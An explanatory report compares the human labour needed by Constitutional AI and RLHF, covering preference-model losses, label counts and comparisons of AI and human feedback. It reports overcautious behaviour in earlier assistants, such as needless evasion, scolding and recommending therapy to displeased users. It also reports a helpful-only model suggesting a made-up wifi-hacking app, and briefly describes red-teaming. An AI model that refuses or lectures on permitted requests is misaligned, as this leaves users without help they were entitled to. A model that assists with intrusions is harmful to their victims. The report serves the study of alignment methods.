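# Does Constitutional AI need less human-labelled data than RLHF?

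## What do people supply in RLHF, and what do they supply in Constitutional AI?

A large language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous ones, so developers train it further. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of the model's answers and training makes the kind of answer they preferred more likely. In December 2022 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a variant called Constitutional AI, in which a model makes some of the comparisons instead of people, using a short list of written principles called the constitution.

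Much of the appeal of Constitutional AI rests on the claim that it needs less human labour. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote that the method gives more precise control over a model's behaviour "with far fewer human labels". In an April 2023 policy memo, also titled *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic called the method "a scalable safety measure" because it takes much less time and fewer resources than collecting tens of thousands of human judgements. A month later, the company argued in *Claude's Constitution* that crowdworkers will struggle to keep up with answers or fully understand them as they become more numerous and complex.

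We can count the labels each method uses, but we can only infer, with less certainty, whether using fewer makes a method scalable. Both the count and the inference depend on exactly where people contribute to each procedure.

### How RLHF turns choices into training

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used RLHF on the narrow task of summarising Reddit posts. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to imitate example answers, in this case summaries written by the posters themselves. Paid labellers then compared pairs of summaries, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the summariser learned to write summaries that the second model scored highly. Eight months before the Constitutional AI paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic applied this approach to open conversation in *Training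 a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but left out the fine-tuning on human-written answers.

In Anthropic's version of RLHF, crowdworkers chatted with a model that gave two answers to each message, and they picked one to continue the conversation. Each choice is a preference label, a record of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The team collected two separate sets of labels. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest answer. For harmlessness, they wrote red-team prompts, which are messages meant to draw a harmful answer from the model, and chose the *more* harmful answer to see how far the model would go. Training then treated the other answer as the better one.

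Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The standard the model learned was therefore implicit in a very large number of individual choices and not written down anywhere.

A preference model, also called a reward model, condenses those choices. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score, for a prompt and an answer taken together. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives its training rule from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). If one writes each strength as e to the power of a score r, this probability comes to depend only on the difference between the two scores. The loss for one label, the quantity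 that training tries to make small, is then

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Here r(chosen) is the preference model's score for the answer the person picked, and r(rejected) is its score for the other answer to the same prompt. The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The logarithm is natural, and the minus sign makes the loss positive because the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative.

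If the chosen answer scores 2 points above the rejected one, the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the rejected answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the labels. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss. Stiennon and colleagues chose the average score of the human-written summaries as the zero point.

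Nothing in the formula depends on who did the choosing, and that is what makes it possible to swap people for a model.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes an answer to a prompt, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score:

total reward = r − λ · D(assistant, starting model)

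The term D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's answers have drifted from those of the initial model, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for this drift. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the answers similar to those the preference model was trained on. In Anthropic's experiments λ was only 0.001, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

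No person takes part in this loop. Once people have supplied the labels for a preference model, it can score any number of answers. In the April 2022 experiments, a language model also wrote most of the prompts, imitating about ten human-written ones at a time. Bai and colleagues point out in the Constitutional AI paper that RLHF had in this way already taken a step towards supervision by machines. People are needed again as the assistant improves, because its answers move beyond the range that the old labels covered and the preference model's scores become less trustworthy. For about five weeks, the Anthropic team therefore had crowdworkers compare answers from its newest models, and retrained roughly every week. RLHF needs new labels for each new model, and whenever developers change their minds about what the model should do.

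### The supervised stage of Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI starts from a helpful-only model, an assistant trained by RLHF on helpfulness labels alone. It follows instructions well, including harmful ones. Bai and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a user who asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The helpful-only model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack, which it made up.

A program then adds a fixed instruction to the conversation, telling the model to identify ways in which its last answer was harmful, unethical, dangerous, illegal and so on. The model writes in its critique that getting into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The program adds a companion instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the model's new version advises strongly against the plan and warns of legal trouble. The program then drops the first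 answer, the critique and both instructions, and adds the user's original question and the revised answer to the training data as an ordinary exchange.

At this stage, each principle is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. The researchers wrote sixteen principles. Many overlap and deal with harm in general, while others are narrower, such as one about material unsuitable for young children and another that uses a caring friend or therapist as the example to follow. The program picks one of these principles at random for each revision. Because a revised answer has the same form as a first answer, it can be critiqued and revised again, and the researchers ran this cycle four times for each prompt. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later ones changed less.

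The principles were not enough on their own, because the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse. To prevent this, the researchers put worked examples of critiques and revisions in the prompt before the real case, a technique called few-shot prompting.

It is unclear how much the critiques contribute. Bai and colleagues read samples from the largest model and found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, though its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers. Skipping the critique made small models' revisions worse but made little difference for large models. The researchers kept the critiques mainly because these might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

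A pretrained model, rather than the helpful-only model, then learns to imitate the revised answers from all four rounds. To stay useful, it also learns from a large share of the helpful-only model's ordinary answers to harmless requests. No crowdworker has marked any answer as harmful in this stage, but human preferences about helpfulness still have an indirect influence because the helpful-only model was trained on them. This stage is meant to reduce the trial and error needed in reinforcement learning by starting it with a model that already tends to answer acceptably.

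### The reinforcement stage and its soft labels

The fine-tuned model now writes two answers to each red-team prompt. In RLHF a crowdworker would compare them, but in Constitutional AI a labelling model, which the 2022 paper calls the feedback model, does so by answering a multiple-choice question. The question contains the conversation, one principle, the two answers as options (A) and (B), and an unfinished sentence to be completed with one of the letters. The principle is chosen at random from a second list of sixteen. One asks for the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". As before, the researchers put a few worked examples in front of the question.

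A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so the program can read off the labelling model's probabilities for (A) and (B) without having it write anything. Suppose that, for the wifi question, answer A declines and explains the privacy problem, while answer B declines and scolds the user. If the labelling model gives (A) a probability of 0.40 and (B) 0.10, with the rest spread over irrelevant continuations, dividing each by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2. This pair of numbers is a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only the winner, as 1 and 0.

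The preference model's loss takes in such labels with a small change, which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives in general form. Each possible outcome receives its own term, weighted by its probability:

loss = −[ 0.8 · log σ( r(A) − r(B) ) + 0.2 · log σ( r(B) − r(A) ) ]

With weights of 1 and 0, this formula is the same as the one for human labels. Under a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, so training keeps pushing the preference model towards greater certainty. Under the soft label, the loss is lowest when σ( r(A) − r(B) ) equals 0.8, which happens at a gap of about 1.39 points. If the gap grew to 4 points, the loss would rise from 0.50 to 0.82.

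Bai and colleagues report that soft labels led to much better results than hard ones. They suspect this is because the labelling model's probabilities are fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 80 per cent are right about 80 per cent of the time. In this respect, the model's labels carried more information than the human labels in the April paper. Crowdworkers could mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but Bai and colleagues used those marks only to discard the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

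The advantage shrinks when the labelling model reasons in writing before it chooses. The researchers tried this with the helpful-only model as labeller. The written reasoning usually favoured one option strongly, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1 and were poorly calibrated. The researchers limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6, which helped more than a range of 0.2 to 0.8. Without the limit, the finished assistants learned to give more extreme responses. Choosing such a limit requires no labels, but somebody has to look at the assistant's answers to do it.

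The remaining steps are the same as in RLHF. The preference model trains on a mixture of harmlessness labels from the labelling model and helpfulness labels from people, and its scores are the reward for reinforcement learning. Constitutional AI as published therefore replaced the human harmlessness labels but kept the human helpfulness labels. In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that its approach had since "evolved significantly" and that Claude uses a new constitution to produce training conversations and answers as well as rankings.

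### AI feedback without a constitution

The 2022 paper, subtitled "Harmlessness from AI Feedback", introduced the term "RL from AI Feedback", or RLAIF. Lambert recalls that this caused some initial confusion about how RLAIF and Constitutional AI relate. RLAIF is the broader idea, covering any training in which a model gives the preference labels, whether or not written principles guide it. Constitutional AI is the early example that started the field. A statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the substitution as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer to another with the probability that a model does. The main questions are then how well the second probability substitutes for the first and how its bias affects the training that follows.

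Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used AI feedback without a constitution, so their method had no critique, revision or random draw of principles. They asked an off-the-shelf model, PaLM 2, which of two answers was better. The shorter of their two instructions contained little more than that question, while the longer one resembled the directions that companies give to human annotators. Because the model's choice depended partly on which answer came first, they had it judge every pair in both orders and averaged the two results into a soft label.

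Lee and colleagues went further than Constitutional AI by using model labels for helpfulness and summaries as well as harmlessness. But they took the prompts and pairs of answers from existing collections of human preferences, so the model replaced people only in labelling each pair.

*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that AI feedback in general is scalable because human labels take considerable resources to gather and a model can supply labels with fewer resources. Comparing human and model labels can help test that argument, but it cannot show that a constitution helps, because a labelling model may do just as well when asked a plain question. The comparison also doesn't test Constitutional AI's supervised stage, which most AI feedback methods lack.

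### Six kinds of human input

Preference labels are the input that people usually count. They are one of six.

| Human input | In RLHF | In Constitutional AI (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | People write them, and a model may add more | The same, with red-team prompts for both stages |
| Example answers | Optional; Stiennon and colleagues used human-written summaries | None written by people for fine-tuning; the model's revisions and the helpful-only model's answers fill the role |
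| Preference labels | People give all of them | People give the helpfulness labels, a model the harmlessness labels |
| Principles | None in the training itself; labellers may receive written instructions | Sixteen for critique and revision, sixteen for comparison |
| Worked examples in prompts | A few, where a model writes extra prompts | Sample critiques, revisions and comparisons, some with hand-written reasoning |
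| Test judgements | People compare the finished models | The same |

A preference label concerns a single pair of answers, while a principle affects every comparison for which the program draws it. A few sentences can therefore shape a whole dataset, and a badly worded principle can damage much of it. Principles are quick to rewrite, though. When early versions of the assistant turned preachy, the researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction and had the model produce new labels. With RLHF, they would have had to brief the crowdworkers again and wait for them to label more comparisons.

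Test judgements are easy to overlook because they often look exactly like preference labels. In the Constitutional AI experiments, crowdworkers again chatted with two models at once and chose between their answers, this time to rank the finished assistants. Bai and colleagues also wrote or reused 438 pairs of answers, which researchers had ranked themselves, to check whether a model could recognise the better one. The instructions given to testers can change the results. In earlier work the team had asked crowdworkers simply to choose the less harmful answer, but for this paper it asked them to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The gap in harmlessness between the helpful-only model and the model trained on both sets of human labels was much smaller than before, which the researchers attributed largely to the new instruction.

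## How many human labels did the original experiment remove, and how many did it keep?

The December 2022 paper gives figures for nearly all the data used in the experiment, and the table below groups these figures by who made each item. Bai and colleagues count each user message, together with the conversation before it, as one prompt, so a chat with four user messages supplies four prompts.

| Item | Number | Made by | Used for |
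|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 135,296 | Crowdworkers | Preference model |
| Harmlessness labels | 182,831 | Labelling model | Preference model |
| Red-team prompts | 42,496 | Crowdworkers | Both stages |
| Red-team prompts | 140,335 | Model | Both stages |
| Helpfulness prompts | 135,296 | Crowdworkers | Both stages |
| Further red-team prompts | 491,142 | Model | Reinforcement learning |
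| Further helpfulness prompts | 474,300 | Model | Reinforcement learning |
| Revised answers | 731,324 | Helpful-only model | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Ordinary helpful answers | 270,592 | Helpful-only model | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Principles | 32 | Researchers | 16 for revision, 16 for comparison |
| Worked examples with written reasoning | 11 | Researchers | 5 for revision, 6 for comparison |
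| Comparisons of trained models | 18,409 | Crowdworkers | Testing |
| Ranked pairs of answers | 438 | Researchers | Testing |

The helpful-only model wrote four revisions for each of the 182,831 red-team prompts and two ordinary answers for each helpfulness prompt, or about a million example answers in total. These did not replace any human-written answers, because Anthropic's version of RLHF had not used any.

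The number 135,296 appears twice because every message from a crowdworker became a prompt, and the choice of answer that followed became a label.

### The share of labels that people gave

The preference model in the Constitutional AI experiment learned from 318,127 labels. People provided 135,296 of them, or about 43 per cent, and a model provided the rest. There were still more human labels than the "tens of thousands" that Bai and colleagues describe as typical of RLHF.

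This percentage is a poor measure of the labour saved, because it depends on how many labels the researchers chose to generate. They had the labelling model judge one pair of answers for each red-team prompt, and a model had also written most of those prompts. With the same amount of work from crowdworkers, the human share of the labels would have been 76 per cent if the researchers had used only the 42,496 prompts written by people, and 12 per cent if they had generated a million harmlessness labels.

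### The labels that people would otherwise have given

A better measure is the number of human labels the same assistant would have needed under RLHF. The April 2022 paper provides this number, since the same company had just trained a helpful and harmless assistant on human labels for both qualities. Bai and colleagues collected about 42,000 harmlessness labels with their first models. They added about 2,000 in a second phase, in which the program drew several answers from the model and showed crowdworkers the best-scoring ones. They collected none in the last phase, when they retrained the models every week. In total, they collected about 44,000 harmlessness labels and about 118,000 helpfulness labels.

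Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) reached matching figures in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an outside audit of Anthropic's public release of the dataset. They counted about 42,000 harmlessness comparisons and found that helpfulness data made up around 73 per cent of the whole, the same share as in the April figures.

The labelling model produced about four labels for every human label it replaced. The next table compares the number of human labels each method needs. It uses the December figure for helpfulness, which is about 17,000 higher than the April total, and assumes both methods need the same tests.

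| What is counted | RLHF | Constitutional AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness labels for training | about 44,000 | 0 | 100% |
| All preference labels for training | about 179,000 | 135,296 | 25% |
| The same, plus comparisons of trained models | about 198,000 | 153,705 | 22% |

One could argue that 44,000 is too low, because the constitutional assistant was trained using 182,831 harmlessness labels. If RLHF had needed that many from people, Constitutional AI would have cut the human training labels by 57 per cent.

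The April paper gives good reason to reject this higher figure. Its models were overcautious, for instance recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues asked whether more harmlessness labels would help and concluded that the problem was the kind of label. A model can score well on red-team prompts by refusing, which is easy to learn and hard to improve on. And because crowdworkers had picked the *more* harmful answer at each turn, the conversations kept getting worse. The data therefore contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, and four times as many labels of this kind would not have filled that gap.

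There is also a case for putting the number of labels removed at zero, because the experiment saved no labelling work. By December 2022 Anthropic already had its 44,000 human harmlessness labels, and it used labels from that period to train the RLHF assistant that it compared with the constitutional one. The experiment did show that training could do without these labels.

Constitutional AI did avoid a second round of human harmlessness labelling. In April the researchers had planned to fix the evasive answers by collecting new labels, with crowdworkers choosing the best answer instead of the worst. In December they wrote principles and had a model do the labelling. Nobody knows how many human labels the new round would have taken, though the first round suggests tens of thousands. Developers also avoid collecting new human labels each time they redefine harm. Bai and colleagues give this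 as one of their four motives for the method, and it is a stronger argument than the size of any single dataset.

The ratio of four model labels to one human label does not show how many model labels it takes to replace a human one, because the two sets of labels cover different answers. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the answers labelled the less harmful of their pair in the human data. They judged only 11.8 per cent acceptable, meaning that the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5 per cent were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The other 43.7 per cent were harmful, but less so than the alternative.

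A crowdworker's choice between two bad answers may be correct and still carries some information, but the preference model can learn little from it about what a good answer looks like. In the December experiment, the labelling model compared answers from an assistant already trained on revised, mostly harmless examples, so its labels could distinguish better ways of declining from worse ones, which the older human labels seldom did.

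### One task produced both the prompts and the labels

Removing a human label does not remove all the human work that went with it. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic collected its red-team data by hiring 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asking them to "make the AI behave badly" in open conversation. The crowdworkers saw two answers to each message, which gave them two chances per turn to catch the model misbehaving. They chose the more harmful answer, and that choice supplied the preference label. About 50 of them carried out roughly 80 per cent of the 38,961 attacks.

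The December researchers took their 42,496 human-written red-team prompts from this earlier work. That number is close to the 42,000 harmlessness labels in the first April batch, so the two sets are most likely largely the same records. If so, nearly all of these prompts came with a human harmlessness label. The researchers set the labels aside, generated two new answers to each prompt, and had the labelling model compare the answers.

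With this method, crowdworkers no longer have to read two answers and choose between them, which may be the slower half of the task when the answers are long or technical. Someone still has to think of the request and, for a prompt from the middle of a conversation, chat with a model to reach that point.

Prompts, however, stay useful longer than labels, which lose value as the assistant's answers change. A developer can put the same prompt to every new model. Ganguli and colleagues published their attacks, so another laboratory could repeat the experiment without hiring anyone to write red-team prompts, if the old ones still covered the harms it cared about.

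Generated prompts further reduce how much people need to write, but this reduction is not due to Constitutional AI. In April, Bai and colleagues had already trained their RLHF assistants on about 369,000 generated prompts and 137,000 from the human data, so people had written 27 per cent of the total. In the December experiment, the reinforcement stage used 1,283,569 prompts, of which people had written 177,792, or 14 per cent. That was about half the April share, but a larger number of human-written prompts. The RLHF and constitutional models in the December paper trained on the same set of prompts, which the researchers fixed in advance to keep the comparison fair.

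The human-written prompts also reflected the crowdworkers' own judgements about harm, which do not appear in the constitution. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic and found racist language, theft, drugs, violence and invasions of privacy, as well as a group they called irrelevant, which included questions such as whether time flows only forwards. The constitution's principles determined how the assistant should respond to a prompt, but the crowdworkers' ideas of misbehaviour strongly influenced which situations it practised on.

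### Human judgements of harm outside the training labels

Bai and colleagues trained the constitutional assistant without human harmlessness labels, but they used such labels to study the method. They trained three large preference models on human labels alone, one for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and one for a mixture of the two, and used them to score the revised answers. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell. They also used scores based on human harmlessness labels to compare revisions made with and without critiques, and to test the effect of adding principles, which made no clear difference to harmlessness. A team with no human harmlessness labels could have run the training but would have needed another way to make these checks.

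The researchers used human labels in a similar way before the experiment. To see whether a model could be trusted to judge answers, they compared language models with preference models on the 438 ranked pairs. They report that those preference models were trained on "several hundred thousand" human labels, more than the roughly 179,000 helpfulness and harmlessness labels counted above. They also tested whether language models could tell harmful conversations from ethical ones, using 254 conversations that a crowdworker and an independent reviewer had both rated at the same extreme of the scale. For another 287 conversations, the models had to pick which of nine kinds of harm a crowdworker had named.

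To test the finished assistants, crowdworkers then ranked 24 snapshots of the various models by making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 others, evidently for harmlessness. These comparisons amount to about two fifths of the 44,000 labels that the method made unnecessary. They do not reduce the saving, because developers would have to test an RLHF assistant as well. In a policy memo of April 2023, Anthropic presented it as a benefit that the method does not require crowdworkers to see potentially offensive answers. That is true of the labelling, but the people who wrote the red-team prompts and tested the assistants for harmlessness had the job of provoking such answers.

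A few human verdicts on harm also entered the training process through the worked examples. In one, a user wants to burn down a house and collect the insurance, and the assistant suggests ways to do it. The sample critique calls this a serious mistake, which is a human-supplied judgement that the answer is harmful. Six other examples reason step by step about two answers and name the better one. These verdicts are very few, but they may still have mattered because the model was shown such examples as it wrote hundreds of thousands of critiques or labels. The arson critique also says that arson "should be condoned", where the writer presumably meant "condemned". One such mistake would matter little among tens of thousands of human labels.

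### What the abstract claims

The abstract of the December paper describes training "without any human labels identifying harmful outputs", which is accurate apart from the handful of worked examples. Its next sentence, that "the only human oversight is provided through a list of rules or principles", is wrong as a description of the whole training process. The discussion section says that "we still relied on human supervision in the form of helpfulness labels", and the acknowledgements thank the workers of three crowdwork companies for "most of the data for our research".

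A kinder reading of the sentence is that "oversight" means oversight of harm, since the paper's subtitle mentions only harmlessness from AI feedback. The principles did provide most of that oversight. Bai and colleagues were also open about the rest. In the introduction they call the preference model a "hybrid" of human and AI, and in a footnote they explain that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They left out human harmlessness labels entirely to demonstrate what the technique could do, and a developer with good human labels would have no reason to discard them.

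Many readers learn about a method from its abstract, and this one leaves out the helpfulness labels, the largest set of human labels in the experiment. Anthropic's later descriptions vary in accuracy. The policy memo correctly states that the method "partly replaces RLHF". In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic wrote that the model "received no human data on harmlessness". That is true of preference labels, but the experiment also used 42,496 prompts that people had written to provoke harm. The same post says the reinforcement stage used AI feedback "rather than" human feedback, without mentioning that people had supplied the helpfulness labels. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further, describing Constitutional AI as a method that "replaces human preference annotation with a set of principles", without limiting the claim to harmlessness.

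The phrase "far fewer human labels" comes from the abstract's last sentence, which doesn't specify the kind of label or the method used for comparison. It is true of harmlessness labels for training, which fell from about 44,000 to none, and that saving matters more each time a developer revises what the assistant should refuse. It is an exaggeration for preference labels as a whole, which fell by a quarter. That reduction is useful, but "far fewer" suggests that human labelling nearly disappeared, when crowdworkers still did the larger job of labelling for helpfulness.

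The experiment kept human labels for judging helpfulness. Bai and colleagues expected that developers could eventually do without these too, by starting from a pretrained model and prompting it extensively, but they did not try it. A developer who followed the published method from the beginning would therefore still have needed 135,296 human choices before applying the constitution.

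## Do AI labels train as good a model as human labels?

Constitutional AI made about 44,000 human harmlessness labels unnecessary, but that matters only if the resulting assistant is as good as one trained on human labels. Anthropic's 2022 paper and a 2023 study by Google researchers were early attempts to test this. Both used models that are now several generations old, and only the Google study directly compared AI labels with human labels.

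### The Elo scores of 2022

Bai and colleagues ranked their assistants by Elo score, a system from chess that turns the results of games into a rating for each player. Here, a "game" was a crowdworker's choice between the answers of two assistants. On the usual scale, the ratings E(A) and E(B) predict how often people will prefer assistant A to assistant B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E(A) − E(B)) / 400))

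A model is expected to win 50 per cent of comparisons against a model with the same Elo rating, 64 per cent if it leads by 100 points, and 76 per cent if it leads by 200. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, and a difference of one point in a preference model's score equals about 174 Elo points.

Ratings let researchers rank two assistants even if no crowdworker compared them directly. That was useful here because the 24 snapshots in the experiment could form 276 pairs. As with preference scores, only the differences between ratings matter, so the most harmless assistant in the group could still be dangerous.

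Each assistant received separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. Among the largest models, which had 52 billion parameters, the constitutional assistants were significantly more harmless than both the helpful-only model and the RLHF assistant, which was trained on human labels for both qualities. They lost little helpfulness, and at any level of helpfulness they were less harmful than the models trained on human labels. When the labelling model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, the assistant was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

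After the supervised stage alone, in which it learned to imitate revised answers, the constitutional assistant was less helpful than both models trained on human labels. It was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than the RLHF assistant. It overtook the RLHF assistant only after the reinforcement stage, in which the model's labels replaced human ones.

Because both assistants had learned helpfulness from human labels, the experiment tested AI labels for harmlessness only.

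### Why the 2022 test favoured the constitutional assistant

Anthropic's crowdworkers labelled the harmlessness data under one standard and judged the finished assistants under another. The older labels favoured evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", because they do no harm, but testers were later told to mark such replies down. This put the RLHF assistant at a disadvantage, because it had learned to be evasive from the older labels.

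The training curves fit this explanation. Late in training, the RLHF assistant's harmlessness rating fell. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was growing more evasive and that the crowdworkers marked it down for this. If so, the human labels trained the assistant to behave as they rewarded, but the test used a different standard.

Most of the earlier labels came from workers on Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but workers from another company, Surge AI, judged the new assistants. If the two groups had different ideas of harm, this too would have counted against the RLHF assistant, which had learned from the first group's choices.

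The assistants also started reinforcement learning from different models, although they shared prompts and training settings. The RLHF assistant started from a pretrained model, whereas the constitutional assistant had already been trained on several hundred thousand revised answers. Some of its lead may therefore come from the revisions rather than the labels. Its preference model was also trained on about four times as many harmlessness labels as the RLHF assistant's.

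A fair test would have needed new human labels, collected under the new instruction, and an RLHF assistant that started from the same revised answers. The paper includes neither, so the ratings cannot show that AI labels are better than human labels, even for harmlessness.

The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that a model's labels can make an assistant much less harmful without any human harmlessness labels. A second measure, which did not depend on the new instruction, also supports this conclusion. In earlier red-teaming work, crowdworkers had rated from 0 to 4 how successful they were at getting a model to say something harmful. Bai and colleagues trained a model to predict these ratings and used it to score 256 answers from each assistant to each of 64 held-out red-team prompts. The helpful-only model became more harmful during training, while the RLHF assistant and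 both constitutional assistants became less harmful. The researchers warn that the scores may be poorly calibrated, since workers differ in how they use such a scale.

The constitutional assistant was "virtually never evasive", but we can't infer from this whether AI or humans give better labels, because the principles and revised answers encouraged non-evasive answers and the old human labels discouraged them. With too much training, the constitutional assistant also scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to red-team prompts.

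### The first direct comparison

Lee and colleagues pointed out that the 2022 paper had not directly compared human and AI feedback, and designed an experiment to do so. They used about 92,000 pairs of summaries from OpenAI's collection of human preferences, and more than 40,000 pairs each of helpful and harmless dialogue from Anthropic's. For each task, they trained one preference model on the original human labels and another on labels that PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, gave to the same pairs.

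The assistants and preference models were all versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model in the same family. For each task, the assistant trained on human labels and the one trained on AI labels started from the same fine-tuned model, which was also the baseline. The two sets of labels were equal in number and covered the same answers, unlike in 2022.

For summaries and helpful dialogue, people ranked the assistants' answers from best to worst, without ties. For harmless dialogue, they judged each answer separately as harmless or harmful, because many answers were equally safe and hard to rank. Three people rated each of about 2,000 cases. Raters often prefer longer answers, so Lee and colleagues also estimated what the results would have been if all the answers had been equally long.

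| Result | AI labels | Human labels | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% | – |
| The same, at equal length | 59% | 61% | – |
| Helpful answers preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% | – |
| The same, at equal length | 61% | 61% | – |
| Answers judged harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |
| The same, at equal length | 91% | 78% | 64% |

For summaries and helpful dialogue, the differences between models trained on AI labels and those trained on human labels were not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the model trained on AI labels 50 per cent of the time for summaries and 52 per cent for helpful dialogue, or 47 and 50 per cent at equal length. With so few cases, the study could have missed a real difference of two or three points, but it rules out a large one.

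Correcting for length matters more for the comparison with the baseline. Both trained models wrote summaries averaging a little over 160 characters, against 132 for the baseline. At equal length, more than half of each model's lead over the baseline in summarisation disappears.

Lee and colleagues also read the summaries for differences that a win rate might not show. The model trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, in one case giving the author's age as 20 when the post never mentioned it, while the model trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A small blind test on 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

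AI labels did clearly better than human labels on harmlessness. The most likely explanation is that the model labelled harm more consistently, or closer to the raters' standard, than Anthropic's crowdworkers had. The evasiveness problem of 2022 cannot easily explain the gap. Raters judged only whether an answer was harmful, and an evasive answer would pass, so human labels that rewarded evasion should have improved the harmlessness score. Poor answers in the data cannot explain the gap either, since both sets of labels covered the same pairs. However, the human labels all came from one early collection, in which crowdworkers often had to choose between two bad answers, so better human labels might have closed the gap.

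In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues used neither preference labels nor a preference model. During reinforcement learning, a labelling model rated each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. People preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's in 74 per cent of comparisons, and the helpful answers in 66 per cent. PaLM 2 Extra-Small itself gave the ratings, so these gains did not depend on a stronger model.

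### Human labels in the Google study

Human labels influenced the AI labels in this study. Lee and colleagues tested different prompts for the labelling model on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled examples per task, and generally used the prompt whose labels best matched the human choices. For summaries, this prompt gave detailed instructions and asked the model to reason first. For helpful dialogue, it asked a plain question and again asked the model to reason first. For harmless dialogue, it asked a plain question and included two worked examples.

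The choice of prompt made only a small difference to agreement. Asking the plain question, without reasoning or examples, gave agreement of 76.1 per cent for summaries, 67.8 for helpfulness and 69.4 for harmlessness, while the best prompts gave 78.0, 69.1 and 72.1 per cent. A developer without human labels could therefore have asked the plain question and come within three points of the best prompts on every task, but could not have checked this.

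Even small differences in how well AI labels agree with human ones can affect the finished model. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisers that differed only in this respect, and people significantly preferred the one whose labels agreed better. The researchers warn against drawing firm conclusions from a single pair of models.

The study also shows that a preference model that agrees more often with human labels does not always produce a better assistant. Lee and colleagues tested how often each preference model gave the higher score to the answer that people had chosen, using pairs it had not seen in training. Preference models trained on human labels did better than those trained on AI labels on every task, scoring 79.3 per cent against 74.2 for summaries, 76.0 against 67.8 for helpfulness, and 72.1 against 69.7 for harmlessness. Yet the assistants trained on AI labels were just as good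 on summaries and helpfulness, and better on harmlessness.

Part of the gap arises because the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels. A preference model can learn the habits of a particular group of annotators, which raises its score on their other choices but doesn't necessarily improve the assistant. For example, the preference model behind the better of the two summarisers agreed with the held-out human labels 74.2 per cent of the time, against 77.9 per cent for the other preference model. Lee and colleagues conclude that the way to judge a preference model is to train an assistant with it and have people rate the result.

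Human labels also depend on who gives them. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from two collections of human feedback, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6 per cent of prompts (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). They argue that many annotators have no settled opinion on such questions and make one up on the spot. Whether a labelling model agrees with such a label may therefore not show whether the model is right.

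### Later comparisons at equal label counts

Few later studies seem to repeat Lee and colleagues' design with newer models and human raters. *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) is the closest, as it also uses two sets of labels for the same pairs of answers. Tao and Li split about 100,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset into two parts. A model with 125 million parameters learned from the human labels on the first part and then labelled the second. Larger models trained on the second part with either the small model's labels or the original human ones.

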